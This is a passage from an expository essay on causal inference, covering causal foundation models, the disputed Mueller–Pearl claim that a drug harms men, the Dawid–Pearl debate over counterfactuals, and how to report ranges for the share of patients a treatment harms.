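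A network trained only for prediction, combined with an explicit formula for identifying the effect, had the lowest error in three of the four main set-ups. An analyst who uses such a formula has to choose the assumptions openly.

The rankings also depend on the test data. Ma and colleagues reported that CausalFM had the lowest error of the three models on data from a US job-training study with simulated outcomes. In a different simulation based on the same study, Jung and colleagues found that CausalFM's mean squared error was nearly ten times CausalPFN's. We would expect such reversals if each network does well on data that resemble its own simulator's.

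*CAFE*, a system from September 2026, predicts what would have happened to a particular individual without a user-supplied causal graph. Its simulator generates only systems with additive, independent errors, and the dataset includes every variable except the errors. Of the two models in the earlier sign-flip example, the simulator could produce only Y = U. An ideal version of CAFE would therefore predict that changing a person's X leaves their Y unchanged, even if the other model were true.

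Within its assumptions, CAFE can represent uncertainty about the graph. Its developers took three normally distributed variables, a treatment T, an outcome Y and a third variable X, with a correlation of 0.5 between each pair. Six causal orderings fit such data equally well. If we raise a person's T by one unit, they imply the following changes in Y:

| Orderings | Change in Y | Weight in CAFE's prior | Weight if Y can't cause T |
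|---|---|---|---|
| Y before T (three orderings) | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| T first (two orderings) | 1/2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| X, then T, then Y | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

With 1,000 observations, CAFE's output was close to the weights in the third column. But those weights come from CAFE's simulator, which draws all orderings with equal probability. If the researchers know that the treatment came before the outcome, the weights in the last column apply, and the expected change in Y doubles from 0.22 to 0.44.

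CAFE also did well on some data that violated its assumptions. In a simulated valve factory with 104 unrecorded variables, it correctly predicted at least 98% of the time whether a part would have passed inspection under a different pressing force. This is encouraging for similar factories, but it doesn't show how CAFE would perform on patients.

Other developers design the simulator to cover the whole identified range. Balazadeh and colleagues study trials in which people may ignore their assigned treatment, and report the range of average effects that the data allow. They warn that if most simulated effects are near zero, the network will be biased toward zero and give intervals that are too narrow, so they simulate a wide range of effects. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* gives some weight to every possible model with finitely many observed values. The 100% interval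 from an ideal network then converges to the identified range, though the probabilities within that range still depend on the simulator.

Users can't change a trained network's prior without retraining it, but they can give the same dataset to networks trained on different simulators and compare the answers. If the developers have published the simulator, users can also generate systems from it, keep those whose data resemble the users' dataset, and see how much the true answers vary among them. Stith and colleagues report that nobody has published research on the quality of these models' priors.

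## A disputed claim that a drug harms men

In *Personalized Decision Making*, the source of the running trial's numbers, Mueller and Pearl argue that researchers can sometimes measure harm. Their trial gives practically the same results for men and women. They combine it with a survey of people who decided for themselves whether to take the drug, and conclude that the drug harms no women but kills 21% of men. The trial alone is consistent with any share from zero to 21% for either sex, so the exact figures must come from the survey or from assumptions about it.

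### Why free choice carries information

Mueller and Pearl start with a simpler trial, in which 10% of patients die in each arm. We can't tell from these results whether the drug affects nobody or saves 10% of people and kills a different 10%.

Now suppose a survey of the same population finds that everyone survived, whether they chose the drug or avoided it. If the drug affected nobody, 10% would have died whatever they chose. So the drug must affect some people, and each of them must have chosen the option they would survive. Nobody would die both with and without the drug, because such people would have died in the survey too. The 10% who die with the drug would therefore survive without it, and the 10% who die without it would survive with it.

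A different survey would give the opposite answer. Suppose that everyone who chose the drug died and everyone who avoided it survived. The drug can't have saved the people who chose it, since they died, and the people who avoided it didn't need saving. So it saves nobody, and because its average effect is zero, it kills nobody either. (This survey is compatible with the trial only if exactly 10% of people chose the drug.)

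The survey adds information to the trial only because of confounding, which is usually a nuisance. People's choices depend on things like how ill they feel, which may also affect how they respond to the drug. Mueller and Pearl describe people's "whims" as proxies for such hidden factors. If choices were unrelated to how people respond, the survey would show the same recovery rates as the trial.

### Working out the result for men and women

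In the main example, the disease is deadly, so recovery means survival. The trial has 1,000 people of each sex in each arm, and the survey covers 2,000 people of each sex.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Trial: recovery if treated | 49% | 48.9% |
| Trial: recovery if untreated | 21% | 21% |
| Survey: share who chose the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Survey: recovery among those who chose it | 70% | 27% |
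| Survey: recovery among those who refused it | 70% | 70% |

Mueller and Pearl apply general bounds that Tian and Pearl derived in 2000. Dawid and Senn reach the same numbers more simply in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, by using the treatment a person would have chosen as a covariate, much like the earlier blood test. The trial didn't record this preference. But if it drew on the same population as the survey, about 70% of the men in each arm would have chosen the drug and 30% would have refused it. For treated men, this means

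0.49 = 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × r

The first term is the men who would have chosen the drug, 70% of whom recover with it according to the survey. The unknown r is the recovery rate of refusers who have to take it. Since 0.70 × 0.70 is already 0.49, r must be zero. For untreated men,

0.21 = 0.70 × s + 0.30 × 0.70

where s is the recovery rate, without the drug, of men who would have chosen it. This must also be zero. The same calculation for women completes the table:

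| Group | Share of that sex | Recovery with the drug | Recovery without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% (deduced) |
| Men who would refuse it | 30% | 0% (deduced) | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% (deduced) |
| Women who would refuse it | 30% | 100% (deduced) | 70% |

The drug can't harm men who would choose it, because none of them would recover without it. It helps 70% of them, or 49% of all men. Among men who would refuse it, none would recover with the drug and 70% would recover without it, so it harms 70% of them, or 21% of all men.

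The drug can't harm any women, because those who would choose it never recover without it and those who would refuse it always recover with it. It helps 27% of the first group and 30% of the second, or 27.9% of all women.

### What depends on coincidence

We get single numbers here only because each group has one treatment whose outcome is certain. For men, the outcome is certain because two pairs of figures match exactly. Among all surveyed men, 49% took the drug and recovered, the same as the recovery rate in the treated arm, and 21% refused the drug and recovered, the same as the recovery rate in the untreated arm.

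Mueller and Pearl acknowledge in a footnote that this is "an extreme case concocted to explain" how the range can narrow. In another footnote, they say they set the recovery rate for treated women at 48.9% instead of 49% to get clean estimates. At 49%, the women who refused the drug would have needed a recovery rate of 100.3% had they taken it.

Without such matches, the survey gives only a range. In every row below, 70% of men choose the drug and the trial results stay the same.

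| Recovery among men who chose it | Recovery among men who refused it | Share helped | Share harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 49% | 21% |
| 65% | 65% | 44% to 49% | 16% to 21% |
| 40% | 60% | 28% to 40% | 0% to 12% |
| 49% | 21% | 28% to 49% | 0% to 21% |

In the last row, preferences have nothing to do with how men respond, so the survey doesn't narrow the range at all.

The conclusion that the drug harms *some* men doesn't depend on such coincidences. If all men take the drug, 49% recover, but if they choose for themselves, 70% do. Only the men who would refuse the drug get a different treatment in the two cases, so at least 21% of men must recover without the drug but not with it. Any survey of the same population in which more than 49% of men recovered would show that the drug harms someone. Sampling error doesn't change this much, since the 95% margin on that 21% is about 4 points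 with samples of this size.

### Whether the two studies describe the same men

Mueller and Pearl say that trialists' usual suspicion of observational studies doesn't apply to their analysis, because it "makes no modeling assumptions whatsoever when interpreting observational studies". They are right that they don't assume the absence of unmeasured confounding, so men can choose the drug for any reason. But the calculation for treated men takes two numbers from the survey, the share of men who choose the drug and the recovery rate among those men, and assumes that both also hold in the trial.

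They do state this premise in the first version of *Personalized Decision Making*, posted in 2021. That version assumes that both studies draw on the same population and that people's response to treatment is "purely biological", so it doesn't matter whether they chose the treatment or were assigned it. In a footnote to the published version, they concede that clinical experts rarely rely on such an assumption. Taking part in a trial creates fears and expectations that can affect how patients respond, and trials recruit people by strict health criteria.

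Dawid and Senn object that the argument requires the two studies to describe the same population, with the same distribution of preferences. This is doubtful even in Mueller and Pearl's story, where the survey takes place after the drug has gone on sale and rumours of unexpected deaths may have put some people off taking it. A man determined to avoid the drug is also unlikely to join a trial in which a coin toss might make him take it.

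If we drop the premise, we can find a rival model in which the drug harms nobody. Suppose the trial enrolled only seriously ill men, while most men in the survey had mild disease. Among the seriously ill, the drug helps 28% and harms none, as in model A. In the survey population, 70% of men recover whether or not they take the drug. This model reproduces every number for men and explains why those who chose the drug and those who refused it recovered at the same rate. The share of men in the trial harmed by the drug could therefore again be anywhere from zero to 21%.

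The data can sometimes refute the premise. Anyone who took the drug by choice and recovered would also recover if everyone took it, and anyone who took it and died would also die. So if the two studies describe the same people,

P(took it and recovered) ≤ P(Y(1) = 1) ≤ 1 − P(took it and did not recover)

Recovery without the drug has similar limits. For men, the limits are 49% to 79% with the drug and 21% to 91% without it. The trial found 49% and 21%, the lowest values the limits allow. If 71% of the men who chose the drug had recovered instead of 70%, the trial result would imply an impossible recovery rate of −2% for refusers had they taken it. We would then have to conclude that the populations differed, that the setting changed how people responded, or that one of the studies was biased.

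Passing the check doesn't show that the premise is true, because the rival model with mild and serious cases passes it too. A real study could also fail the check by chance. If the true probabilities matched exactly, as they do for men, samples of this size would violate at least one limit more than three-quarters of the time. Researchers would need a statistical test of whether the violation is too large to be sampling error.

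Mueller and Pearl (2023), in *Personalized Decision Making under Concurrent-Controlled RCT Data*, consider a weaker premise, that only the difference in recovery rates between a trial's arms can be trusted. Doctors often distrust the rates themselves because placebo effects and selective recruitment might distort them, but trust the difference because they think these distortions cancel out. If we use only the 28-point difference for men, their formulas imply that the drug helps between 28% and 58% of men and harms between zero and 30%. The claim that it harms any men therefore depends on trusting the recovery rates.

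The finding that the drug harms no women still holds. The drug can help only women who took it and recovered (18.9% of those surveyed) or who refused it and died (9%), so it helps at most 27.9%. The average effect, which is the share helped minus the share harmed, is also 27.9 points, so the share harmed must be zero. This still assumes that the average effect in the trial holds for the women in the survey.

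Researchers could avoid combining two studies by asking trial participants which treatment they would choose before assigning one at random. They could then directly measure how refusers fare on the drug, but only for refusers who agree to take part, and only if people would do what they say.

### Should men take the drug?

Dawid and Senn argue that even a correct figure for harm shouldn't affect the decision. If we know nothing about a man except his sex, he has a 49% chance of surviving with the drug and a 21% chance without it. If he refuses it because it would harm 21% of men, he lowers his chance of survival by 28 percentage points. They call Mueller and Pearl's approach "dangerously misguided" and say nobody should use it in practice.

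Mueller and Pearl reply, in effect, that people can reasonably care about more than the average. They return to the drug with a 10% death rate in each arm, and suppose that it also gives temporary pain relief. If it affects nobody's survival, everyone should be happy to take it. If it saves 10% and kills 10%, they say, the risk will scare away people who don't urgently need the relief, while those whose suffering is unbearable may accept it for a chance of being saved.

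This example isn't very convincing because the chance of dying is 10% with or without the drug in both cases. A patient who cares only about surviving and avoiding pain should take the drug in either case. Refusing it makes sense only for someone who thinks dying from the drug is worse than dying from the disease.

Their second reason involves private information. Someone whose relative took the drug and recovered may believe that they are safe from its harmful effects. If the drug affects nobody, this belief is irrelevant, but if it kills some people and saves others, a good reason to think you're not in the first group is also a good reason to take it. (A single relative's recovery is weak evidence, of course.)

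The third reason seems the strongest. If the drug kills 21% of men, it is worth looking for a marker that identifies them, because doctors could then withhold the drug from those men and raise recovery among men from 49% to 70%. Under model A, there would be no such men to find. Dawid and Senn's comparison of 49% with 21% is enough to decide whether to treat a man we know nothing else about, but not whether to look for a marker.

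Mueller and Pearl's data already contain such a marker, the man's own preference, as Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) point out in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*. The drug lowers the recovery rate by 70 percentage points among men who would refuse it and raises it by 70 points among men who would choose it. So if we accept the premise about the two studies, the best policy for men is to let them choose, and 70% will recover. Treating all women is better than letting them choose, because 48.9% would recover instead of 39.9%.

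The policy for men works only as long as they keep choosing as they did in the survey. Some men who would have refused the drug may take it and die if they hear that most men who choose it survive.

### Two definitions of harm

The rejoinder was part of an exchange that began with Sarvet and Stensrud's *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine* (2023), which distinguishes two meanings of harm. Counterfactual harm, the kind discussed so far, occurs when treatment makes a particular patient worse off. A 2026 critique, *Counterfactual harm*, notes that this definition is common in the literature. Interventionist harm occurs when treatment lowers the expected outcome for patients with the same relevant recorded characteristics, and trials can measure this.

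Mueller and Pearl responded that a counterfactual approach is "vital for effective decision-making policies", and gave the men's data as a case where only that approach detects harm. Sarvet and Stensrud answered that the comparison was unfair because Mueller and Pearl had used the survey only in the counterfactual analysis. When the other analysis also uses the survey, it detects harm too. They prove that the two analyses always agree about harm when the two studies can be combined. The data then imply that the drug harms someone if and only if it lowers average recovery among people who would choose it or among people who would refuse it.

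Under the Fréchet bounds, recovery rates prove harm in a group only if treatment lowers that group's recovery rate. The theorem therefore covers whether the data prove that harm exists. Two people can agree about that and still decide differently if they disagree about how bad harm is.

Sarvet and Stensrud describe when this disagreement can matter. Suppose we assign a value to treating each type of patient, such as +1 for one the drug helps, −1 for one it harms, and 0 for one who always recovers or never recovers. The values for "helped" and "harmed" then have the same sum as the values for "always recovers" and "never recovers". Whenever these sums are equal, the best decision depends only on the two recovery rates, and the swap that turned model A into model B doesn't change the total value.

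Which model is right does matter if we count harming a man as three times as bad as helping one is good, perhaps because doctors should "first, do no harm". For every 100 men, treating everyone is then worth +28 under model A but 49 − 3 × 21 = −14 under model B. We can't tell from the trial which model is right, so we need another rule to decide. If we minimise the largest possible regret, we treat, because we could lose 14 by treating but miss out on 28 by not treating. If we avoid the worst case and count no treatment as zero, we don't treat. Sarvet and Stensrud note that analysts using different rules can keep reaching different decisions however much data they collect.

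They also point out that when policy-makers give harm extra weight and the outcome is death, "in general, more people will die". In this example, treating no one would lead to 28 more deaths per 100 men. Someone might accept those deaths on principle, as many people do when they object to killing one person to save two. But the analogy is imperfect, because doctors giving this drug don't know whom it will kill, and it raises each patient's own chance of survival.

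*The Application Matters* (2026) uses Russian roulette to illustrate the problem. You have to play with a six-chamber gun that has one bullet, unless you switch to a seven-chamber gun that also has one. Switching lowers your risk of death from one in six to one in seven. If the outcomes with the two guns are independent, switching saves you with a probability of 14.3% (1/6 × 6/7) and kills you with a probability of 11.9% (5/6 × 1/7). In that case, if you count being killed by the switch as more than 1.2 times as bad as being saved by it is good, you should keep the six-chamber gun, even though it is more likely to kill you.

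If we instead assume that anyone who would survive the six-chamber gun would also survive the seven-chamber one, switching harms nobody, and you should switch no matter how much weight you give to harm. Each person plays only once, so the death rates for the two guns can't show which assumption is right.

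## Keeping, replacing and reporting a question the data cannot answer

In the Russian roulette example, no number of recorded deaths could show how many people the switch would kill. An analyst facing such a question can drop it, replace it with one the data can answer, or keep it and report a range. Philip Dawid made the best-known case for dropping such questions in *Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (2000), which the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* published with replies from Pearl and several others.

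### Two models of a headache

Dawid's usual example is taking aspirin for a headache. Suppose that in a large trial, headaches last a median of 60 minutes with a placebo and 45 minutes with aspirin. The logarithm of the duration is normally distributed in each arm, with a standard deviation of 0.6.

An analyst who uses potential outcomes gives each person a pair of log-durations, one for each tablet, and might assume that the pairs are bivariate normal with correlation ρ. *Statistical Causality from a Decision-Theoretic Perspective* (Dawid, 2014) points out that no data can identify ρ, because every value of it implies the same two distributions for the two arms.

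The average difference between a person's two log-durations doesn't depend on ρ. But Dawid (2020), in *Causal Inference Isn’t What You Think It Is*, a set of lecture slides, notes that the average *ratio* of a person's two outcomes does. So does the effect on someone whose treated outcome we have already seen. Here is what three values of ρ imply for the trial:

| Correlation ρ | Average ratio of a person's headache with aspirin to the same headache without it | If a headache lasted 30 minutes with aspirin, its median length without |
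|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 40 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 49 minutes |
| 0 | 1.07 | 60 minutes |

In the first row, aspirin shortens every headache by a quarter. In the last row, it lengthens headaches by 7% on average, because a few people who would have had very short headaches without it have much longer ones with it. Data from a trial of any size would fit both rows equally well.

Dawid thought this violated the principle that models no observation could tell apart should not lead to different inferences, which he called Jeffreys's Law in the 2000 paper. He also warned there that conclusions about counterfactuals can be sensitive to assumptions that nobody can check. According to Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), Dawid called the table listing both of each person's potential outcomes a "metaphysical array".

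Dawid also objected to what the paper called fatalism, the idea that both of a person's responses already exist before treatment and we merely uncover one of them. How long a headache lasts might depend on a stressful phone call twenty minutes after the tablet. *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* argues that potential responses make sense only if the present state of the universe and the laws of physics completely determine the future. Even then, it says, we have to predict from the limited information we have.

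### Deciding with two distributions

In Dawid's alternative, the person with the headache compares two distributions of a single outcome, the headache's duration, with and without aspirin. They choose a loss function, which measures how bad each duration would be, and take the option with the lower expected loss.

In the example, someone who wants shorter headaches on average should take aspirin, because headaches last an average of 54 minutes with it and 72 without. Someone who mainly dreads headaches of more than two hours should also take it, because the chance of one is 5% with aspirin and 12% without, and neither person needs to know ρ to decide.

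The trial is useful to someone deciding whether to take aspirin because they can regard themselves as similar to the people in it. Their outcome should then follow the distribution in the aspirin arm if they take aspirin, and the distribution in the other arm if they don't. This approach has no missing outcomes, so Dawid asks whether Holland's fundamental problem belongs to causal inference or only to the potential-outcomes approach.

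The method can also handle some questions that seem to require counterfactuals. Take the earlier survey in which 70% of men chose a drug. To find the drug's average effect on men who would choose it, Dawid's formula divides the difference between two recovery rates by the share who choose the drug:

(recovery when men choose − recovery if nobody takes it) / share who choose it = (0.70 − 0.21) / 0.70 = 0.70

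This is the same 70-point benefit as before. It still requires the trial and the survey to describe the same men, but it doesn't require any man to have a pair of outcomes.

The share of patients harmed can't be written as a comparison of two distributions, so Dawid's approach can't express it. He considers this an advantage. In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), he complains of researchers who pretend to identify quantities that "only become identifiable because you've invented something".

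### Pearl's reply

Pearl (2000), in *The Logic of Counterfactuals in Causal Inference*, answered that scientific laws are full of counterfactuals. Ohm's law gives the voltage across a resistor at every current, including currents we didn't apply, and we can apply only one at a time. Nobody calls the law metaphysics, because we can test it by changing the current. Such tests work because a resistor stays much the same from one moment to the next, and we often can't assume that of patients.

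Pearl also denied that outcomes have to be fixed when treatment begins. If the background variable U includes everything that affects the person, before *and after* treatment, then the phone call is part of U. This makes the view seem much less fatalistic, but it still assumes that some complete list of causes would fully determine the outcome.

Pearl's main argument was that Dawid's warning is "either empty or self-contradictory". If a conclusion has no practical consequences, he argued, it doesn't matter that it depends on an assumption we can't check, and if it does have consequences, we can use them to test the assumption.

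The second half of this argument seems wrong. Suppose a court thinks a drug probably caused a death and orders the company to pay damages. The payment is a practical consequence, but nothing that happens afterwards will show whether the patient would have lived without the drug. Likewise, a regulator who puts enough extra weight on harm would approve the drug in the running trial under model A and reject it under model B, even though approving it would lead to the same number of recoveries under either model.

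Pearl proposed a test for cases that can repeat. Someone whose headache went away after aspirin might ask whether the aspirin was responsible. Pearl interprets the answer as a prediction of how likely aspirin is to help with that person's next headache. We can check that prediction by following people over time.

In the running example, if the illness came back, we could withhold the drug from patients who had recovered with it. If each patient's response type is stable, 43% of them would recover without the drug under model A and none would under model B. But if response types change at random between episodes, 21% would recover under either model. Pearl acknowledges that the test requires people's characteristics to stay the same. We also can't learn about a fatal illness this way.

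Pearl challenged Dawid to express the question about the past headache without counterfactuals. Dawid recalls that the paper Pearl was answering had already argued that some form of counterfactual logic appears unavoidable for such questions. But people can still use counterfactual language carelessly. Pearl notes that epidemiologists usually answer the question by dividing the average effect by the success rate among the treated, often without fully stating the conditions this requires. In Senn's headache example, with success rates of 60% and 50%, this gives 17%. The data are compatible with any value from 17% to 83%, and reporting 17% as the answer assumes that paracetamol never prevents a recovery.

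Pearl objects more broadly that Dawid restricts which theories we may use, when restricting which questions we claim to have answered would be enough. He compares this to banning division from arithmetic to prevent division by zero. He also says that Babylonian astronomers predicted the sky more accurately than the Greeks, but that a Greek, Eratosthenes, measured the size of the Earth because the Greeks speculated about what lay behind the observations.

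Causal inference itself provides some evidence for this. Pearl observes that researchers could have derived most of the field's main results without counterfactuals, but in fact used them. Dawid accepts Balke and Pearl's bounds for trials in which some patients ignore their instructions, yet the models at the ends of those bounds contain people whose behaviour is completely determined, such as compliers and defiers. Pearl suggests that sceptics treat such models as limits of ordinary probability models, much as irrational numbers are limits of rational ones. We can treat models A and B the same way and use them to find the range, whether or not any patient really has a fixed response type.

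### A flaw in the model or a limit of the evidence

Glenn Shafer, one of the discussants who did not oppose Dawid's paper, also rejects counterfactuals as a foundation for causal inference. He explained why to epidemiologists in *Comments on “Estimating Causal Effects” by Maldonado and Greenland* (2001).

Sander Greenland, another discussant, took the other side. When Greenland and colleagues corrected Demidenko's D-value in 2020, they treated the lack of identification as a real limit of what a trial can show, not as a defect of the potential-outcomes framework. If a patient asks how many people a drug harms, and the trial can't show this, a good framework should make that obvious.

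The D-value supports their view. Demidenko's formula compares two distributions, as Dawid recommends, and contains no counterfactuals. The mistake was in how Demidenko described the result, and to explain that mistake, Greenland and colleagues had to write down both outcomes for the *same* patient, with and without treatment. People will keep asking about harm in plain English even if statisticians remove it from their notation, and a wrong answer is easier to correct if we can state the question.

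Dawid's worry is still justified, because the notation that exposes the problem also makes it easy to assume a value for ρ and continue the analysis. But we can address this by reporting the assumption.

### The dispute since 2021

The two sides have moved closer on questions about what a treatment will do. Dawid's 2021 restatement of the decision-theoretic approach includes an "intent-to-treat" variable, the treatment a person would get if nobody intervened. In the survey of men, this is the man's preference. Richardson and Robins (2023) call the new version a "marked advance", partly because the variable is needed to define the effect of treatment on the people who would take it. They show that a slightly reworked version of Dawid's theory matches their single-world intervention graphs. Dawid published a response in 2024.

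This agreement covers quantities that involve one treatment at a time. In *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects*, Dawid and Musio (2021) repeat Dawid's earlier view that counterfactuals are necessary for questions about the causes of past outcomes. So neither side rules out counterfactuals entirely. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what counterfactuals mean when outcomes are partly random.

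Pearl assumes that adding unobserved variables can make any probabilistic model deterministic. Dawid doubts that such variables always exist, and *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, December 2025) argues that Dawid is right, even if the world is deterministic at the most detailed level.

In a simple version of Beckers's argument, a property X can be 1, 2 or 3, nothing in nature divides these values further, and Y always equals X. Researchers record only whether X is 1. If it is, Y must be 1, but otherwise Y could be 2 or 3.

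To remove the randomness, we could add a variable W that says whether Y will be 2 or 3. But Beckers requires every variable to describe something real and every combination of values to be possible. Both values of W would then have to be possible when X is 1, which would divide a property we said could not be divided.

Beckers argues that nobody has a good general rule for choosing variables that avoids the problem, so it isn't enough to say that the researchers should have recorded X itself. Some concepts, such as "civil war" or "inflation", may not correspond to any precise set of microscopic facts. Beckers acknowledges that the argument assumes there is a most detailed level of description. We also can't tell from the argument whether any particular medical trial has this problem.

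Unlike Dawid, Beckers still wants to give counterfactuals a meaning in such models. The proposal is that once a model includes *every* cause of the outcome, we should treat the potential outcomes as independent given those causes. Dawid briefly suggested this in 2000, and Robins and Greenland used a similar assumption in their reply. It gives the share harmed a single value, but the value depends on which causes we include:

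| Causes of recovery, supposedly complete | Share harmed in the running trial |
|---|---|
| The drug | 10.7% |
| The drug and severity | 9.1% |
| The drug and whatever the blood test measures | 6.7% |

At most one of these lists can be complete, and an unrecorded gene would make all three wrong. Beckers says the method is useful only where we can establish that a list is complete, mainly in systems people built, such as computer programs and manufacturing processes. The method therefore gives us no reason to report 10.7% for patients.

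**A stable parameter instead of an average.** Battey and Edgar (2026), in *Treatment Effect*, criticise potential outcomes on different grounds. To set aside the problem of missing outcomes, they imagine that every patient has a perfect twin, so that we can see what happens with and without treatment. They then ask whether the average difference between twins is worth knowing.

In one of their examples, each patient has a baseline log-odds of recovery γᵢ, and treatment adds the same amount Δ for everyone:

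P(recovery if untreated) = e^γᵢ / (1 + e^γᵢ)

P(recovery if treated) = e^(γᵢ + Δ) / (1 + e^(γᵢ + Δ))

Suppose Δ is log 4, so treatment multiplies everyone's odds of recovery by four. A patient with a 50% chance of recovery has odds of 1 to 1. Treatment raises those odds to 4 to 1, which is a chance of 80%.

| Recovery if untreated | Recovery if treated | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 21 points |
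| 50% | 80% | 30 points |
| 90% | 97% | 7 points |

A trial of patients like those in the second row will find an average effect of 30 points, while a trial of patients like those in the third will find 7. Yet the treatment multiplies the odds by four in both trials. Battey and Edgar conclude that the average effect depends on characteristics patients had before treatment, so we can't extrapolate it to new patients. They quote the statistician R. A. Bailey, who in 40 years of practice never worked with a random sample from a fixed population.

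This is a good reason to look for an effect that stays the same across patients. But if researchers record each patient's baseline risk, they can also recalculate the average effect for a new population.

The odds multiplier has a problem too, because it changes if we leave out a cause. Suppose treatment multiplies every patient's odds of recovery by four. Without treatment, half of patients have a 10% chance of recovery and half have a 90% chance. If we don't know which are which, we will see recovery rise from 50% to 64%, which multiplies the odds by only 1.8. Battey and Edgar accept that a wrong model can mislead, and they stress the need to check it.

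We also can't use the parameter to identify who was harmed. For patients whose recovery rate rises from 50% to 80%, the share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 20%. Battey and Edgar have suggested a different replacement for the average effect, but someone who wants to know how many patients were harmed will still need a range.

### When a replacement is good enough

Whether to replace a question depends on what the answer is for. These replacements all use quantities that an experiment could measure:

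| Original question | Replacement | When the replacement falls short |
|---|---|---|
| What share of patients does the drug harm? | How does the drug change recovery in each group we can recognise? | The decision-maker gives harm more weight than benefit |
| How much of the drug's effect runs through blood pressure? | How would patients do on a version that doesn't raise blood pressure? | Nobody can make such a version |
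| Did the drug cause this patient's death? | Does the drug raise the risk of death for similar patients? | A court has to assign responsibility |

For a doctor choosing a treatment, the first replacement is usually as good as the original. If the doctor wants as many patients as possible to recover, the two recovery rates are all the doctor needs to know. A drug company reformulating a product should prefer the second replacement, since it is about something the company could sell.

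A court can't change its question so easily. Suppose that recovery in the running trial means survival, and the family of a treated patient who died sues the manufacturer. Of all treated patients, 51% died, and between zero and 21% died because of the drug. The probability that the drug caused this death is therefore between zero and 41% (21/51). If the trial is the only evidence and the patient resembled those in it, the family can't show that the drug was more likely than not the cause, because the whole range is below 50%. The court can therefore decide without knowing which model is right.

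Now suppose the patient had tested negative on the blood test. In that group the drug raises the death rate from 88% to 96%, so the answer to the replacement question is yes. But the drug harmed only 8% to 12% of these patients, so the probability that it caused this particular death is between 8% and 12.5%, and a court that answered the replacement question instead could reach the wrong verdict.

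People trying to explain a past event are in the same position as the court. An engineer investigating a crash to learn which part to redesign can often test the part afterwards, so a replacement question may be enough. A family may want to know why someone died even if no decision depends on it, and they can't learn that from a better estimate of the average.

### A report for the running trial

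Manski's "law of decreasing credibility" is that stronger assumptions make conclusions less credible, and he calls reporting that ignores this "incredible certitude". One of his examples is the US Congressional Budget Office, which must predict how a complicated bill will affect the deficit over ten years and has usually given a single figure with no range. Manski also repeats a story in which President Lyndon Johnson supposedly said "ranges are for cattle" to an economist who had offered him one.

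Officials who have to make one decision don't necessarily need one number. If both ends of the range support the same decision, a single number adds nothing. If they support different decisions, the choice depends on the assumption used to get a single number, and reporting only that number hides this.

A report can make this clear in six steps:

1. Define the estimand.
2. Describe the data, including how people came to be treated.
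3. Give the range without any assumption about pairing, and state the sampling error separately.
4. Add assumptions one at a time, with the range that each one leaves.
5. Say what evidence could refute each assumption.
6. Give the decision at both ends of the range.

For the running trial, with 1,000 patients in each arm, the first three steps look like this:

| Step | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | The share of patients who would recover if untreated but not if treated: P(Yᵢ(1) = 0 and Yᵢ(0) = 1) |
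| Data | A coin toss decided who got the drug; 49% of treated and 21% of untreated patients recovered |
| Range | 0% to 21% |
| Sampling error | Extends the upper end to about 23.5% |

The report should also give the average effect, which is 28 points with a 95% interval from 24 to 32.

The fourth and fifth steps go together. The weakest assumption below is that patients who would recover without the drug are at least as likely as other patients to recover with it. If so, at least 49% of the patients who would recover without the drug would also recover with it, so the drug can harm at most 51% of them, or 10.7% of all patients.

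| Assumption about pairing | Share harmed | What could refute it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 21% | Nothing to refute, but a failure of randomisation would undermine the range |
| Those who would recover untreated do at least as well on the drug as others | 0% to 10.7% | Results by group that put harm above 10.7% |
| The two outcomes are independent | 10.7% | Results by group that exclude 10.7% |
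| The drug harms nobody | 0% | Any group in which the drug lowers recovery |

The last two rows are alternatives, and each is a special case of the second row. Many doctors would accept the assumption in the second row, because patients who are healthier to begin with usually do better on any treatment. Fewer would accept exact independence. Researchers should choose the rows before they see the results, so that they can't pick the assumption that gives the answer they hoped for.

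The sixth step requires someone to say how bad harm is. Let each patient helped count as +1 and each patient harmed as −w. Treating 100 patients is then worth:

| Weight on harm (w) | If the drug harms 0% and helps 28% | If the drug harms 21% and helps 49% | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +28 | +28 | Treat |
| 2 | +28 | +7 | Treat |
| 3 | +28 | −14 | Depends on the pairing |

The value at the harmful end is 49 − 21w, which reaches zero when w is 2.33. Anyone who gives harm less weight than that should approve the drug, whatever they believe about pairing. Under the assumptions in the second row, the limit rises to about 3.6 (38.7/10.7). A regulator can therefore check whether the assumption would change the decision before arguing about whether it is true.

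If the report's summary has room for only one figure on harm, it should give the range "0% to 21%". If it gives 10.7%, the same sentence has to mention the independence assumption, because many people will never see the table.

Suppose the researchers later obtain the blood test results, which narrow the range to 4–9% and so refute both independence and the claim that the drug harms nobody. The results also change the decision, because 53% of all patients will recover if doctors treat only those who test positive, compared with 49% if everyone gets the drug.
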